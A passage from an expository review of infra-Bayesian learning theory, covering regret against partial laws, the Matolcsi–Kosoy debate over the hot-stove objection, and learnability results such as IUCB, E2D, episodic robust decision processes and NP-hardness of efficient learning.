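1. Let θ* be the actual environment, and let M be any true law in H, meaning one that θ* never violates.
2. The regret against M is a maximum over all environments consistent with M, and θ* is one of them. So T·V(M) minus the expected total reward in θ* is at most R(T).
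3. Dividing by T shows that the expected average reward is at least V(M) − R(T)/T.
4. The same algorithm satisfies this inequality for every true law in H, including the one with the highest value.

In the long run, the average reward approaches or exceeds the value of the best true law in the class. If the true laws have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the regret after a million rounds is at most 10,000, the agent averages at least 0.59 per round. The agent doesn't have to work out which laws are true, and θ* doesn't have to be in H or even computable.

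A law can be true even if it describes very little of the environment. For example, suppose a source emits bits in pairs, and the agent guesses both bits of each pair, earning 0.5 for each correct guess. The second bit is always 0, while the first comes from a process far too complicated for the agent to model.

Like the earlier law about every fourth symbol, the law "every even bit is 0" leaves the other bits to Murphy, so its value is 0.5, the reward for the second bit alone. Any algorithm that learns a class containing this law must earn at least about 0.5 per round, whatever produces the odd bits. If the class also contains the law "every even bit is 0, and every odd bit is 0 with probability at least 0.8 whatever came before", and that law is also true, the guarantee rises to 0.5 + 0.5·0.8 = 0.9.

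Ordinary regret can't give this result, even if the agent's list includes every environment in which the even bits are 0. If the odd bits are a fixed sequence, the best policy for that environment guesses all of them correctly and earns 1 per round. But an agent that doesn't know the sequence guesses only half the odd bits correctly when averaged over all possible sequences, so it earns at most 0.75 per round on average. So for any number of rounds, its regret is at least 0.25 per round on some sequence.

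Vinayak Pathak, a reader of Brittany Gelb's introduction to the subject, suggested keeping ordinary regret but using a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, over environments. The agent would minimize its worst average regret across the distributions in the set. This measure includes ordinary Bayesian regret and worst-case regret as special cases. Kosoy objected that it doesn't help when the true environment is missing from the candidates, since each candidate is still a complete environment, and Pathak agreed.

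Bayesian methods can sometimes find a partial regularity too. Solomonoff induction is an idealized predictor that considers every computable sequence and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi reports a theorem about it by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011). It shows that if every even bit has the same value, the predictor eventually forecasts the even bits correctly, even if the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Matolcsi complains that such a simple fact should not need a hard theorem. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, so no real agent can run it.

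### What the agent must still get right

The guarantee is only as strong as the best true law in the class. The law "anything might happen" is always true, but its value is 0 in the example with pairs of bits, so if the class contains no other true law, the agent is guaranteed nothing.

A true law also can't have exceptions. If one even bit in a thousand is 1, "every even bit is 0" is false. If the exceptions occur independently at random, "each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.99" is still true, and its value is 0.495. But if some mechanism puts the exceptions at definite positions, this second law is also false, because the bits at those positions are certain to be 1. The agent would then need a law with some memory, such as "at most one even bit in any hundred is 1".

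Another reader of Gelb's introduction asked how to justify probabilities over laws if the truth is outside the hypothesis space. Kosoy answered that the class probably contains "a non-trivial law that is a coarsening of the truth", meaning a law that is true and informative but leaves out detail. Kosoy suggested building such a class from a prior that favors simple descriptions of the whole world. That prior is too hard to compute with, so Kosoy would replace each description with a manageable law that is true whenever the description is.

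This construction makes it plausible that the class contains a true law, but doesn't show that the law constrains reward much. That depends on whether the world has regularities that are both simple and useful, so Kosoy's "probably" is a judgment about the world, not a proven result.

A larger class is more likely to contain a good law but weakens the guarantee for each law. If an agent keeps its regret low on average over a prior, its regret on a law with weight w can be as much as 1/w times that average, or 1,000 times the average for a law with weight 0.001.

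### Other ways to handle a wrong model

Some researchers keep exact models and add an error term to the regret bound. If the real environment is ε away from the nearest model, average regret settles near some multiple of ε instead of going to zero. Appel and Kosoy object that most of this work covers only model-free methods, which estimate how good actions are without modeling their effects. The approach also typically requires the model to be accurate everywhere, while realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions.

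Suppose the spacecraft's simulator predicts a success rate of 0.9 for gentle maneuvers and is wrong by at most 0.01 about them, but could be wrong by 0.6 about violent ones. A bound based on the largest error would allow an average shortfall of about 0.6, even if the craft never needs a violent maneuver. A law can restrict the success rate of gentle maneuvers to between 0.89 and 0.91 and allow any rate from 0 to 1 for violent ones. If success has a reward of 1, the law's value is 0.89.

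A different approach lets the environment change its behavior between episodes and compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. This benchmark is demanding because it rises whenever the environment turns out to be exploitable. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies it for a learner that cannot see its opponent's actions, and proves a lower bound on regret that is exponential in the length of the episode. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) describes this exponential dependence as generally necessary for sublinear regret against that benchmark.

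*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves a separate bound of the same kind with a simple argument. The benchmark is the best policy whose choices can depend on the opponent's earlier moves in the episode.

1. Each episode has H steps. At each step the learner and the opponent both choose 0 or 1. Only the last step counts, and the learner gets 1 if the two choices match.
2. The opponent tosses a fair coin for every choice. The learner's expected reward is 0.5 per episode, whatever it does.
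3. There are 2^(H−1) possible sequences of opponent moves before the last step. If the number of episodes T is below 2^(H−2), most episodes begin with a sequence that occurs in no other episode.
4. In hindsight, a policy can use that sequence to look up the opponent's last move. It gets 1 in at least three quarters of the episodes on average, so the learner's regret is at least T/4.

With 32 steps per episode, the bound holds for about a billion episodes. The hindsight policy does well only because it is a table of past coin tosses, which would be useless in the next episode. The learner has no regret if the benchmark is instead 0.5, the value of the law "the last move is a fair coin toss whatever came before".

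Tian and colleagues avoided the difficulty by comparing the learner with the minimax value of the game, which is the most it could guarantee against the worst opponent, and obtained regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Their benchmark is the value of a law, with the opponent in the role of Murphy. Its drawback is that it doesn't rise when the real opponent plays badly, whereas the hindsight benchmark does. An infra-Bayesian agent has to exploit the opponent's weakness only if some law in its class describes that weakness.

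Appel and Kosoy's approach grew out of *robust Markov decision processes*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a robust one, they determine a set of distributions, and nature picks from the set. Most learning research on these models assumes that each set is a ball centered on the process that generates the training data. Usually, the agent is trained in a simulator, which is the center, and then deployed in a physical world somewhere inside the ball. This requires an accurate simulator and a learner that can model it exactly. Appel and Kosoy drop both requirements, so their agent learns directly from the world and the sets can have any convex shape.

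The shape of the set matters even for the pairs of bits. If distance is the share of probability that has to move, a ball centered on "the odd bit is a fair coin and the even bit is 0" needs a radius of 0.5 to allow any odd bit. That ball also contains distributions in which the even bit is 1 half the time, so the guaranteed reward drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

### Mistakes that low regret permits

Matolcsi's earlier policy plays the worthless action Y until the symbols stop alternating, then switches to X. Infra-Bayesian regret rules this policy out if the hypothesis class includes the law "the symbols can be anything". That law has value 1, because X always gives a reward of 1, but Murphy can keep the symbols alternating so that the policy never switches to X and gets 0.

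Matolcsi brings the problem back by letting the symbols affect the reward. For example, suppose the reward in each round is 1, reduced by 0.5 if the symbol is 1 and by another 0.05 if the agent plays Y. The agent's actions still don't affect the symbols, so X is always better. Each law in the class restricts the probability of a 1 to an interval that is the same in every round.

Under "the symbols can be anything", Murphy can show a 1 in every round. This breaks the pattern at once, so the agent switches to X and earns about 0.5 per round. If Murphy keeps the symbols alternating, the agent keeps playing Y and averages 0.7, because half the symbols are 0. The first option gives the agent less, so Murphy shows only 1s. The value of the law is also 0.5, so the policy has almost no regret. Under a law that keeps the probability of a 1 below some number less than 1, the pattern soon breaks, as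 it does under any bandit, and the regret again goes to zero. The policy therefore learns the whole class, even though it plays Y forever if the symbols always alternate.

This outcome is consistent with the theorems. In the alternating world, X would earn 0.75 per round, while the only true law in the class has a value of 0.5. None of the agent's laws accounts for the other 0.25, and the agent can lose any or all of it and still satisfy the regret bound. The bound rules out a repeated mistake only if the mistake loses more per round than this unexplained reward.

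A richer class of laws leaves less reward unexplained. A law that distinguishes odd from even positions describes the alternating sequence exactly. No finite-state law exactly describes the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position, but a partial law can come close. About 60.8 percent of positions are square-free, so X earns about 0.696 per round on this sequence. The table gives an illustrative calculation for several true laws, each requiring a 0 at certain positions and leaving the rest to Murphy.

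| Positions where the law requires a 0 | Length of the repeating pattern | Value of the law | Unexplained reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.500 | 0.196 |
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | 0.625 | 0.071 |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 36 | 0.667 | 0.029 |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 44,100 | 0.687 | 0.0095 |

Playing Y loses 0.05, so the law about multiples of 4 does not rule it out, but the law about multiples of 4 or 9, which Matolcsi uses, does. If Y lost only 0.01, the agent would need the law in the last row, whose pattern repeats every 44,100 positions. Partial laws help, but they may have to be very detailed to prevent small mistakes.

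The false promises in Morse code can also fool an infra-Bayesian agent. Suppose the prior gives a lot of weight to laws that force Murphy to announce a reward for playing Y and then deliver it, and very little to any other law that forces Murphy to send messages. If Murphy were free to choose the symbols, it would show only 1s, so when a message appears, the agent infers that Murphy was forced to send it and that the promise is therefore true. The agent plays Y, and the same thing happens with the next message.

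This example needs a contrived prior. A prior that favors simple laws might give as much weight to the opposite law, that playing X will bring the reward. Matolcsi points out that such a prior might also rescue a Bayesian agent, so the example doesn't clearly favor either theory.

### The hot stove

Matolcsi's best-known objection is a story about an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Rain and a stubbed toe don't surprise the agent, since it expects the worst from everything its laws leave open. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick to make it touch the stove. Then it finds a coin, and the sunshine and the coin are worth more than avoiding a burn. Murphy would never allow that much good luck just to cause one burn, so the agent has no plan for this situation and may as well touch the stove. In the calculation above, the unexplained reward now exceeds the loss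 from the mistake. Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, because it needs a lot of good luck that no law in the class explains.

Kosoy replied in the comments that an agent might touch the stove to explore, because some hypotheses imply that touching it is occasionally useful. People who experimented with chemicals may also have looked foolish before chemistry produced fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that this agent has already explored and been burned many times. It seems wrong that good weather can remove the agent's guarantee of avoiding a known harm.

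Kosoy then conceded that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural learning algorithm still wouldn't do it. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follows the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if doing so were optimal under some plausible hypothesis. This defense is reasonable, but it relies on how the algorithm picks its policy, which the regret bound does not cover. It also assumes that the algorithm chooses sensibly when a hypothesis has several best policies.

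To make that assumption precise, Kosoy proposed requiring the agent to converge to a "robustly optimal" policy for the true law, meaning a limit of the policies that are best when a little noise is added to the law. With noise, pleasant surprises sometimes happen, so the policy has to respond to them sensibly. Kosoy soon withdrew the proposal, because several laws can be true at once and they may have no best policy in common. Suppose action b reduces reward by a tenth as much as a bad observation does. If anything might happen, the only robustly optimal policy is never to take b. But the same world may also satisfy a more detailed law, under which b sometimes causes good observations and taking b after a good observation can be worthwhile.

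Kosoy tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove from time to time, because with a rich enough prior it can never be certain that the stove always burns and that touching it has no hidden benefit.

### Laws about averages

The best remedy Matolcsi had heard of is to include laws about average luck. Stated in terms of reward, one such law is that the stove always burns and everything unrelated to it brings at least c per round on average. If the class includes such laws for many values of c, one of them should come close to the truth and leave little reward unexplained.

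The difficulty is choosing the period for the average. Suppose the law requires at least 40 good observations in every 100 rounds. If the runs of good and bad observations keep getting longer, a bad run will eventually last more than 100 rounds and break the law. The same happens with any other fixed period.

The average could instead cover the agent's whole life, weighted by the discount factor γ. But the law would then change with γ, and learnability is defined for laws that are fixed before γ approaches 1. Matolcsi gives an example of what can go wrong: the law "the stove burns you a certain number of times and then turns things to gold", where the number is about half the agent's lifespan. Suppose an ordinary round pays 0.5, touching the stove pays 0, and every round pays 1 once the gold appears, after 0.5/(1 − γ) touches. An agent that starts touching at once earns about 0.61 if the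 law is true. If the stove just burns forever and the agent stops after that many touches, it earns about 0.30. An agent that never touches the stove earns 0.5 either way. Any policy has regret of at least about 0.07 in one of the two cases, and a longer life doesn't help because the required number of touches grows with it.

This example shows that a class can't freely admit laws that depend on γ, but laws about average luck may still be learnable. In the example with X and Y, always playing X has zero regret under every law that only sets a minimum for the lifetime average of the symbols' contribution. A definition of learnability that admitted these laws but excluded the one about gold might therefore work, though Matolcsi didn't see how this idea alone could solve the problem.

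Matolcsi and Kosoy also disagree about how much detail useful laws need. Matolcsi considers infra-Bayesianism an improvement on classical learning theory but suspects an agent would need unfeasibly detailed laws to do well. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that some prior is both rich and practical to compute with. One argument is that a version of Solomonoff's prior with limited computing time almost qualifies, and fails only because some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. The other is that deep learning, a fairly simple method, works across many domains, and Kosoy thinks the mathematical explanation is probably a prior of this kind. Kosoy doesn't specify in either argument which laws such a prior would contain.

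## Which infra-Bayesian hypothesis classes can be learned, and how fast?

An agent can guarantee the value of every true law on its list only if it has an algorithm whose regret against all of them grows more slowly than time. Some lists make this impossible. For example, an exact environment is also a law, so an infra-Bayesian agent at the three doors does no better than a Bayesian one if it treats the two environments as separate hypotheses. Researchers have found algorithms for other lists, but they learn at very different speeds, and only some could run on a computer.

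### Bandit laws

A *bandit law* gives each action a credal set that is the same in every round. For example, action 1 might produce a good observation with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and action 2 with probability at least 0.1. Murphy can choose a different distribution from an action's set each round.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* contains a short proof that an agent with finitely many actions can learn any class of bandit laws. The agent plays the action with the best average reward so far and explores the others less and less often, but never stops exploring.

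1. Some action a* has an expected reward of at least v in every round, whatever Murphy does. The agent keeps returning to a*, so its average reward from a* eventually stays above v − ε, for any small ε, with probability close to 1.
2. Outside the exploration rounds, the agent plays another action only while that action's average is at least as high as the average of a*. If it drops lower, the agent switches.
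3. So any action that takes up a lasting share of the rounds has paid about v or more per round, averaged over all the times the agent played it.
4. Adding up the actions gives an average reward of at least about v, less whatever the agent lost while exploring. The share of exploration rounds goes to zero, and so does the regret.

The argument also works for discounted rewards, because the discounted total is a weighted average of the agent's average rewards over the first 1, 2, 3, … rounds. As γ approaches 1, almost all the weight falls on the averages over many rounds.

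Murphy knows the policy in advance, so it might try to deceive the agent by making a bad action look good. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5 and the law allows action B to give any reward from 0 to 1. Murphy gives 1 for B a thousand times and then gives 0. The agent keeps playing B until B's average reward falls to 0.5, which takes another thousand rounds. Over the 2,000 rounds, the agent has received an average of 0.5 per round, the same as it would have received from A. Outside the exploration rounds, the agent's losses relative to A can't exceed its earlier gains. In the exploration rounds, Murphy can give 0 for B without first giving high rewards.

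This policy doesn't use the list of laws, so it learns all bandit laws at once. The proof gives no rate, but Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that a standard algorithm, Exp3, gives one. Exp3 chooses actions at random, giving more weight to those with higher estimated rewards. With K actions and T rounds, its total reward falls short of that of the best fixed action in hindsight by at most Õ(√(KT)), where Õ means "up to a constant and logarithmic factors". Since a* would have earned at least v per round, the same bound holds for infra-Bayesian regret. Average regret per round then shrinks like √(K/T), so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

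This bound is weak because it depends on K. If an action is a complete plan for a ten-step task with five states and three choices at each step, there are 3⁵⁰ deterministic plans, or about 7 × 10²³. The bound is vacuous until the number of rounds exceeds that figure. To learn faster, the agent needs laws that let it infer something about one action from the results of another.

### Laws with states

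Bandit laws also cannot express how past actions change the present situation, but *finite-state laws* can. A finite-state law has a finite set of hidden states, and for each state and action it gives a credal set of distributions over the next state. The agent sees an observation that depends on the state, but not the state itself. The law is *communicating* if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that gets it from one to the other with probability 1, no matter what Murphy does within the law. The earlier law that requires a 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 is a communicating finite-state law. Its states are the 36 positions in the repeating pattern, and the agent passes through all of them whatever it does.

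Matolcsi states that any class of finite-state communicating laws is learnable and credits the theorem to Kosoy, but gives no proof, reference or rate of learning. None of the other works discussed in this section proves the theorem. It is plausible because the corresponding theorem for exact models is standard, but for now it rests on Matolcsi's report. The missing proof and rate matter because this is the only result here about an agent that lives one continuous life in a world with changing states. The other results divide the agent's life into separate rounds or episodes.

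### Linear laws

In the thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy allows infinitely many actions and assumes instead that each law restricts the expected outcome by linear equations. These equations depend on the action and on a vector of unknown numbers that the agent has to learn.

One of the thesis's examples has three outcomes, the last with a reward of 1 and the other two with a reward of 0. The possible probability distributions form a triangle with one outcome at each corner. The agent's action is an angle x. The law confines the distribution to a straight line through the center of the triangle, at an angle of x + θ, where θ is unknown. Murphy can pick any point on the line inside the triangle. If the line is parallel to the side between the two zero-reward outcomes, every point on it gives the rewarding outcome a probability of 1/3. At any other angle, Murphy can pick a point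 where that probability is lower, in some cases 0. The agent must therefore find the x that makes the line parallel to that side.

Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound". It works in cycles.

1. The agent keeps a set of parameter vectors that fit the data so far. At first the set contains all of them.
2. From this set it picks the vector whose law has the highest value, and it plays the best action for that law.
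3. It repeats the action and averages the outcomes until the average is precise enough to make the set much thinner in some direction. With D_Z parameters, the reduction is at least by a factor of 2(D_Z + 1).
4. It discards every vector whose equations the average outcome violates by more than chance can explain, and begins a new cycle.

The agent is pessimistic about what Murphy will do under each law but optimistic about which law holds. This optimism is safe because, if the action yields at least the reward the chosen law guarantees, the agent has no regret, since that guarantee is at least as high as the true law's value. If the action yields less, the outcomes contradict the chosen law and the agent learns something. Up to logarithmic factors, this can happen only about D_Z² times before the set is too thin for errors to matter. The agent may never identify the true law if Murphy's choices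 keep yielding at least the guaranteed reward, but it then has no regret.

With D_W equations, the regret of IUCB after T rounds is

Õ( (R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √T ),

plus a term that does not grow like a power of T. The number of actions does not appear. The two geometric parameters S and R have no counterpart in the ordinary theory of linear bandits.

S is between 0 and 1, and measures how far the equations are from being tangent to the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1, a law confines the expected outcome to a horizontal line, and Murphy picks the rightmost point of the disc on that line. If the line passes through the center, moving it up by 0.01 shortens Murphy's reach by only about 0.00005. If the line is at height 0.98, moving it up to 0.99 shortens the reach from 0.199 to 0.141, nearly six times the distance the line moved. S is small in this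 second case, where the same small error about the law has a much larger effect on the estimated reward.

R works like a condition number in numerical analysis. It is large when an error in the parameters shows up far more strongly under some actions than others, so a law can look almost right under one action and be badly wrong under another.

Both parameters are harmless in many natural cases. A law that fixes the probability of one event, or of one event given another, has S = 1. An example is "the valve opens on a fixed but unknown share of commands". If a law fixes the probabilities of m logically independent events, S is at least 1/m. But no analysis could remove the parameters altogether, because Kosoy constructs families of problems in which any bound proportional to √T must grow at least roughly like the square root of 1/S, and others in which it must grow at least like the cube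 root of R. IUCB's bound is proportional to both 1/S and R, so a tighter bound may be possible.

The restriction to equations is more serious, because many useful laws are inequalities, such as "this maneuver succeeds at least 90 percent of the time". Kosoy uses a limiting case to show how slow learning can be with inequalities. The outcomes form a ball in D dimensions, and each law keeps the expected outcome on one side of a plane through the ball. With rewards scaled to [0,1], the best action guarantees 0.25, and any action more than 60 degrees away from it guarantees 0. The agent therefore has little to guide its search for the right direction, and regret grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.9 for D = 21. At that rate, a tenfold reduction in average regret takes ten billion times as many rounds. Inequalities don't cause this problem when there are only a few actions,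 because the simple policy for bandit laws works for credal sets of any shape.

IUCB's regret grows only logarithmically in T under a further assumption. Whenever an action is optimal under one law but suboptimal under another whose value is no higher, the two laws' predictions for that action must be at least some distance g apart. IUCB then soon detects when it has chosen such an action by mistake. The resulting regret bound is proportional to (log T)/g, although its dependence on R, S and the number of parameters is worse.

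### A general test for learnability

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* studies what makes a class learnable in general, rather than analyzing one kind of law at a time. Appel and Kosoy adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for exact models. The coefficient measures how much reward an agent might be missing under laws that its own actions would not rule out.

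The definition needs a distance between distributions. The squared Hellinger distance between μ and ν is 1 minus the sum of √(μ(o)ν(o)) over all outcomes o, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Let F be the agent's current forecast, which gives one outcome distribution for each action. For a law M, let d²(a) be the squared distance from the forecast for action a to the nearest distribution that M allows. It is 0 if the forecast obeys the law. The "fuzzy" version of the coefficient is

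dec_ε(F) = min over p of max over μ of E[ V(M) − (forecast reward of a) ], subject to E[d²(a)] ≤ ε².

Here p is the agent's distribution over actions, and μ gives the laws weights that add up to at most 1. The agent chooses p to keep the expected shortfall low. An imaginary opponent chooses μ to make it high, but can use only laws that the agent's actions would barely test. The version is fuzzy because a law that exceeds this limit by a factor of two can still count at half weight.

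A small illustrative calculation shows the balance. Action A always pays 0.5, and the forecast gives B a probability of 0.4 of paying 1. One law agrees with the forecast exactly. Another requires that probability to be at least 0.6, so its value is 0.6. If the agent plays B with probability p, the forecast implies a sacrifice of 0.1p. The squared distance between probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.0202, so the opponent can give the second law a weight of at most ε²/(0.0202p), and each unit of weight adds 0.1 to the shortfall. The total,

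0.1p + 0.1·ε²/(0.0202p),

is lowest at p ≈ 7ε, where it is about 1.4ε. For ε = 0.01, the agent should try B in about 7 percent of rounds. As ε shrinks, so does the need to explore.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, called Estimations to Decisions or E2D, makes this calculation in every round. It obtains a forecast from a separate estimator, finds the best p, draws an action from it and observes the outcome. It then drops any law whose accumulated squared distance from the forecasts has exceeded a limit β. The regret against each law in the class is at most

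2T·dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where dec_ε is now the coefficient for the worst possible forecast. The number β limits the total squared distance between the forecasts and any true law, α limits the total amount by which the forecasts overestimate reward, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. Because ε shrinks like 1/√T, a coefficient proportional to ε gives regret of order √T.

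In the ordinary theory, an accurate forecast cannot overestimate reward by much, but a forecast that obeys a law can. Suppose the true law is that an action's reward is at least 0.7, its actual reward is 0.8, and the estimator keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecasts obey the law but are too high in every round. The estimator therefore has to obey the law without overestimating reward by much. Appel and Kosoy build such an estimator, modeled on a prediction market.

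Each law has a bettor that bets against the market whenever the market's forecast violates the law. Another bettor, the pessimist, bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. A third kind spreads its bets evenly, only to prevent division by zero. In every round the market sets its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth will stay the same whatever happens. If a law is true and the forecasts keep violating it, its bettor makes a steady profit. But no bettor can own more than the total wealth, so the forecasts must eventually satisfy every true law. The pessimist's bets prevent persistent overestimates of reward in the same way.

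For a class of m laws, this gives β ≤ ln(2m/δ), almost the same as for Bayesian updating with exact models. With a million laws and δ = 0.01, β is below 20 for any number of rounds T. The limit α on overestimates grows like √T and is about 0.005 per round after a million rounds. For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy cover the class with finitely many laws and "fatten" each one to include all nearby distributions. If a law in the class is true, so is the fattened version of the covering law nearest to it. This doesn't work with exact models, because a slightly wrong exact model is false.

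These results nearly settle which classes are learnable in the strict sense that a single algorithm has regret of at most order T^p, for some p below 1, against every law in the class. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and there is an estimator whose errors grow slowly, E2D learns the class. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn it. The exact rate is less certain. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, E2D's bound is of order T^(3/4), apart from the contribution from estimation error, while the best known lower bound is of order √T.

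For the linear laws in Kosoy's thesis, the method reduces the bound's dependence on the number of parameters from D_Z² to D_Z, as in ordinary linear bandits. With 20 parameters, the new bound is about 20 times lower, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Episodes

An episodic robust Markov decision process models a task that restarts after every H steps, for T episodes. At each step, the agent sees which of S states it is in and chooses one of A actions. (Here S is the number of states, not the measure of an angle as before.) The agent does not know the law's credal sets, which cover both the reward and the next state and can differ from step to step.

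Tian and colleagues proved a bound of Õ(H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3)) for games against an unseen opponent, and it also applies to this problem. The bound does not depend on how many moves the opponent has, which is essential if the opponent is Murphy choosing from a continuous set. Appel and Kosoy lower the bound to Õ(H√(S³AT)).

They do so by showing that the agent needs to consider only a simple kind of law. For each step and state, such a law recommends one action and sets a minimum for the expected sum of that action's reward and a value assigned to the next state. It allows anything to happen after any other action. Every robust decision process has a simplified law of this form that is true whenever the original law is. Low regret against the simplified law implies low regret against the original. The simplified laws are inequalities, but they do not cause the slow learning seen in Kosoy's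 ball, because each state offers only A actions to try.

With H = 10, S = 5, A = 3 and a million episodes, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound is 10² × 15^(1/3) × 10⁴, or about 2,470,000. The newer one is 10 × √(125 × 3 × 10⁶), or about 194,000. The older bound is almost 13 times as large, partly because the two measure reward differently. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per step, and so up to 10 per episode. Appel and Kosoy assume that, under at least one behavior the law permits, the expected remaining reward never exceeds 1, whatever the agent does. Dividing the older bound by 10 to put both on a similar scale reduces it to about 247,000, or 0.25 per episode, compared with 0.19 for the newer bound.

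| Episodes | Older bound per episode, rescaled | Newer bound per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 billion | 0.025 | 0.006 |

On this scale, the newer bound is lower only once T exceeds S⁷A. That threshold is about 234,000 episodes here and 30 million with ten states.

In November 2026, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* gave an algorithm with a regret bound of Õ(H^(3/2)·S·√(AT)) against an arbitrary unseen opponent. This bound depends less strongly on the number of states than Appel and Kosoy's, and it measures regret against a more demanding benchmark than the value of the game. The algorithm keeps a collection of candidate predictions of future losses, each tied to a policy, and uses them to plan within states and across the whole episode.

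### Learning in a reasonable amount of time

All these bounds count rounds or episodes, not the computation the agent needs between them. IUCB searches a set of laws for the one with the highest value, and E2D solves a minimization against all weightings of the laws. Kosoy's thesis does not analyze how much computation is needed, and neither do Appel and Kosoy, who list an efficient √T algorithm for episodes as an open problem. Researchers had found one only for when the learner can see the opponent's moves, and Murphy's moves are not visible.

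Kosoy and Pathak found the first class of linear laws with infinitely many actions for which a learner provably achieves √T regret in polynomial time. Their setting is a special case of the one in Kosoy's thesis. An action x is a point in a ball, an outcome y is a point in another ball, and the reward is linear in both. A law requires the expected outcome to satisfy Cy + Bx + d = 0, with unknown matrices B and C and an unknown vector d. The action can shift the allowed set but not rotate it, because C is the same for all actions. The equations must also stay at least a distance S from tangency, in the sense of the disc example.

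Their learner begins by assuming that Murphy can do almost nothing and adds to Murphy's options as it sees them used, whereas IUCB begins with all laws and discards the false ones. The combinations of action and expected outcome that the law allows lie in a flat subspace, and the learner represents the part it has seen so far by an ellipsoid that starts small and grows. An ellipsoid suits this better than a list of exact directions because individual outcomes are noisy.

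A simple version of the algorithm works in blocks of n rounds.

1. If some action has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, the learner plays it for the whole block, since it knows nothing about what Murphy can do there.
2. Otherwise it plays the action with the best worst case over the outcomes inside the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid omits some of Murphy's options, so this estimate is optimistic.
3. At the end of the block it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid in that direction. If not, it changes nothing.

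If a block leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, its average outcome was among those the learner had planned for, so the reward was close to the optimistic estimate. The noise in an average of n outcomes is about 1/√n, so the regret is at most about √n for each such block and T/√n for all of them together. A block that stretches the ellipsoid can have regret as large as n, but each stretch increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n such blocks. The total regret is roughly n + T/√n, and the best choice, n = T^(2/3), gives regret of order T^(2/3).

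This version wastes time when an action turns out badly at once, because it still finishes the block. The improved version has no fixed block length. It also replaces the sharp edge of the ellipsoid with a penalty that grows with the distance an outcome lies outside it, and it chooses the action with the highest value of

min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ·(penalty of y) ].

After every round, the learner computes the penalty of the average outcome so far and multiplies it by the number of rounds in the block. Once the product reaches 1, it ends the block and stretches the ellipsoid. A block therefore ends after a few rounds if the penalty is large, but may last thousands if it is small. Each block adds about λ to the regret, and each round adds about another 1/λ. There are about log T blocks, so setting λ = √T makes the total regret Õ(√T). No algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors,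 because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of order √T.

Choosing the action is the hard computation because the learner must maximize a quantity that is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves one maximization with a quadratic objective and six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the actions and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock published a polynomial-time method for such problems in 2016. Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes, with the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T. However, the factor in front of √T can grow like 1/S², compared with 1/S for Appel and Kosoy's slower method.

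Kosoy and Pathak prove that three small generalizations of this setting are *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient algorithm for any of them would also give efficient algorithms for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

- The outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. This is the most inconvenient case, because the probability distributions over any finite list of observations form a simplex.
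- The actions form a polytope, such as a cube. (If they form a simplex, the problem is easy, because the agent can treat each corner as a separate action and run Exp3.)
- The action can rotate the allowed set as well as shift it. Kosoy's thesis permits such laws, so no efficient algorithm can cover everything that IUCB covers unless the common belief about NP-hard problems is wrong.

The proof for the cube shows that finding the best action can be as hard as maximum cut, the well-known NP-hard problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. The action assigns each point i in a network of n points a number xᵢ between −1 and 1, and the law makes the guaranteed reward rise with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all linked pairs. The best action gives every point either −1 or 1, and these values define the two groups. A cube in n dimensions has only 2n faces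 but 2ⁿ corners, and the learner has no quick way to find the best corner.

In these three cases, the agent could not find the best action efficiently even if it knew the true law. An efficient learner would make this possible, because a planner could simulate Murphy, let the learner play against the simulation, and copy one of its actions at random. Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's constructions, each law corresponds to a hidden group of k people who all know one another, and an agent that knows the law can name the group. The reward is the share of pairs in the named group who know each other. Murphy shows the agent the same full list of acquaintances in every round, and this list is consistent with the law for any such group it contains. To keep its regret low, the agent would have to find such a group itself, which is again NP-hard.

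These hardness results cover the worst case as the number of dimensions grows. Algorithms that work well on the laws an agent is likely to meet could still exist, as could efficient learners for other restricted classes. But the results make a √T bound by itself weak evidence that anyone could build the learner.

The table lists the main results, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column gives the feature of each setting that prevents a single action from doing permanent damage.

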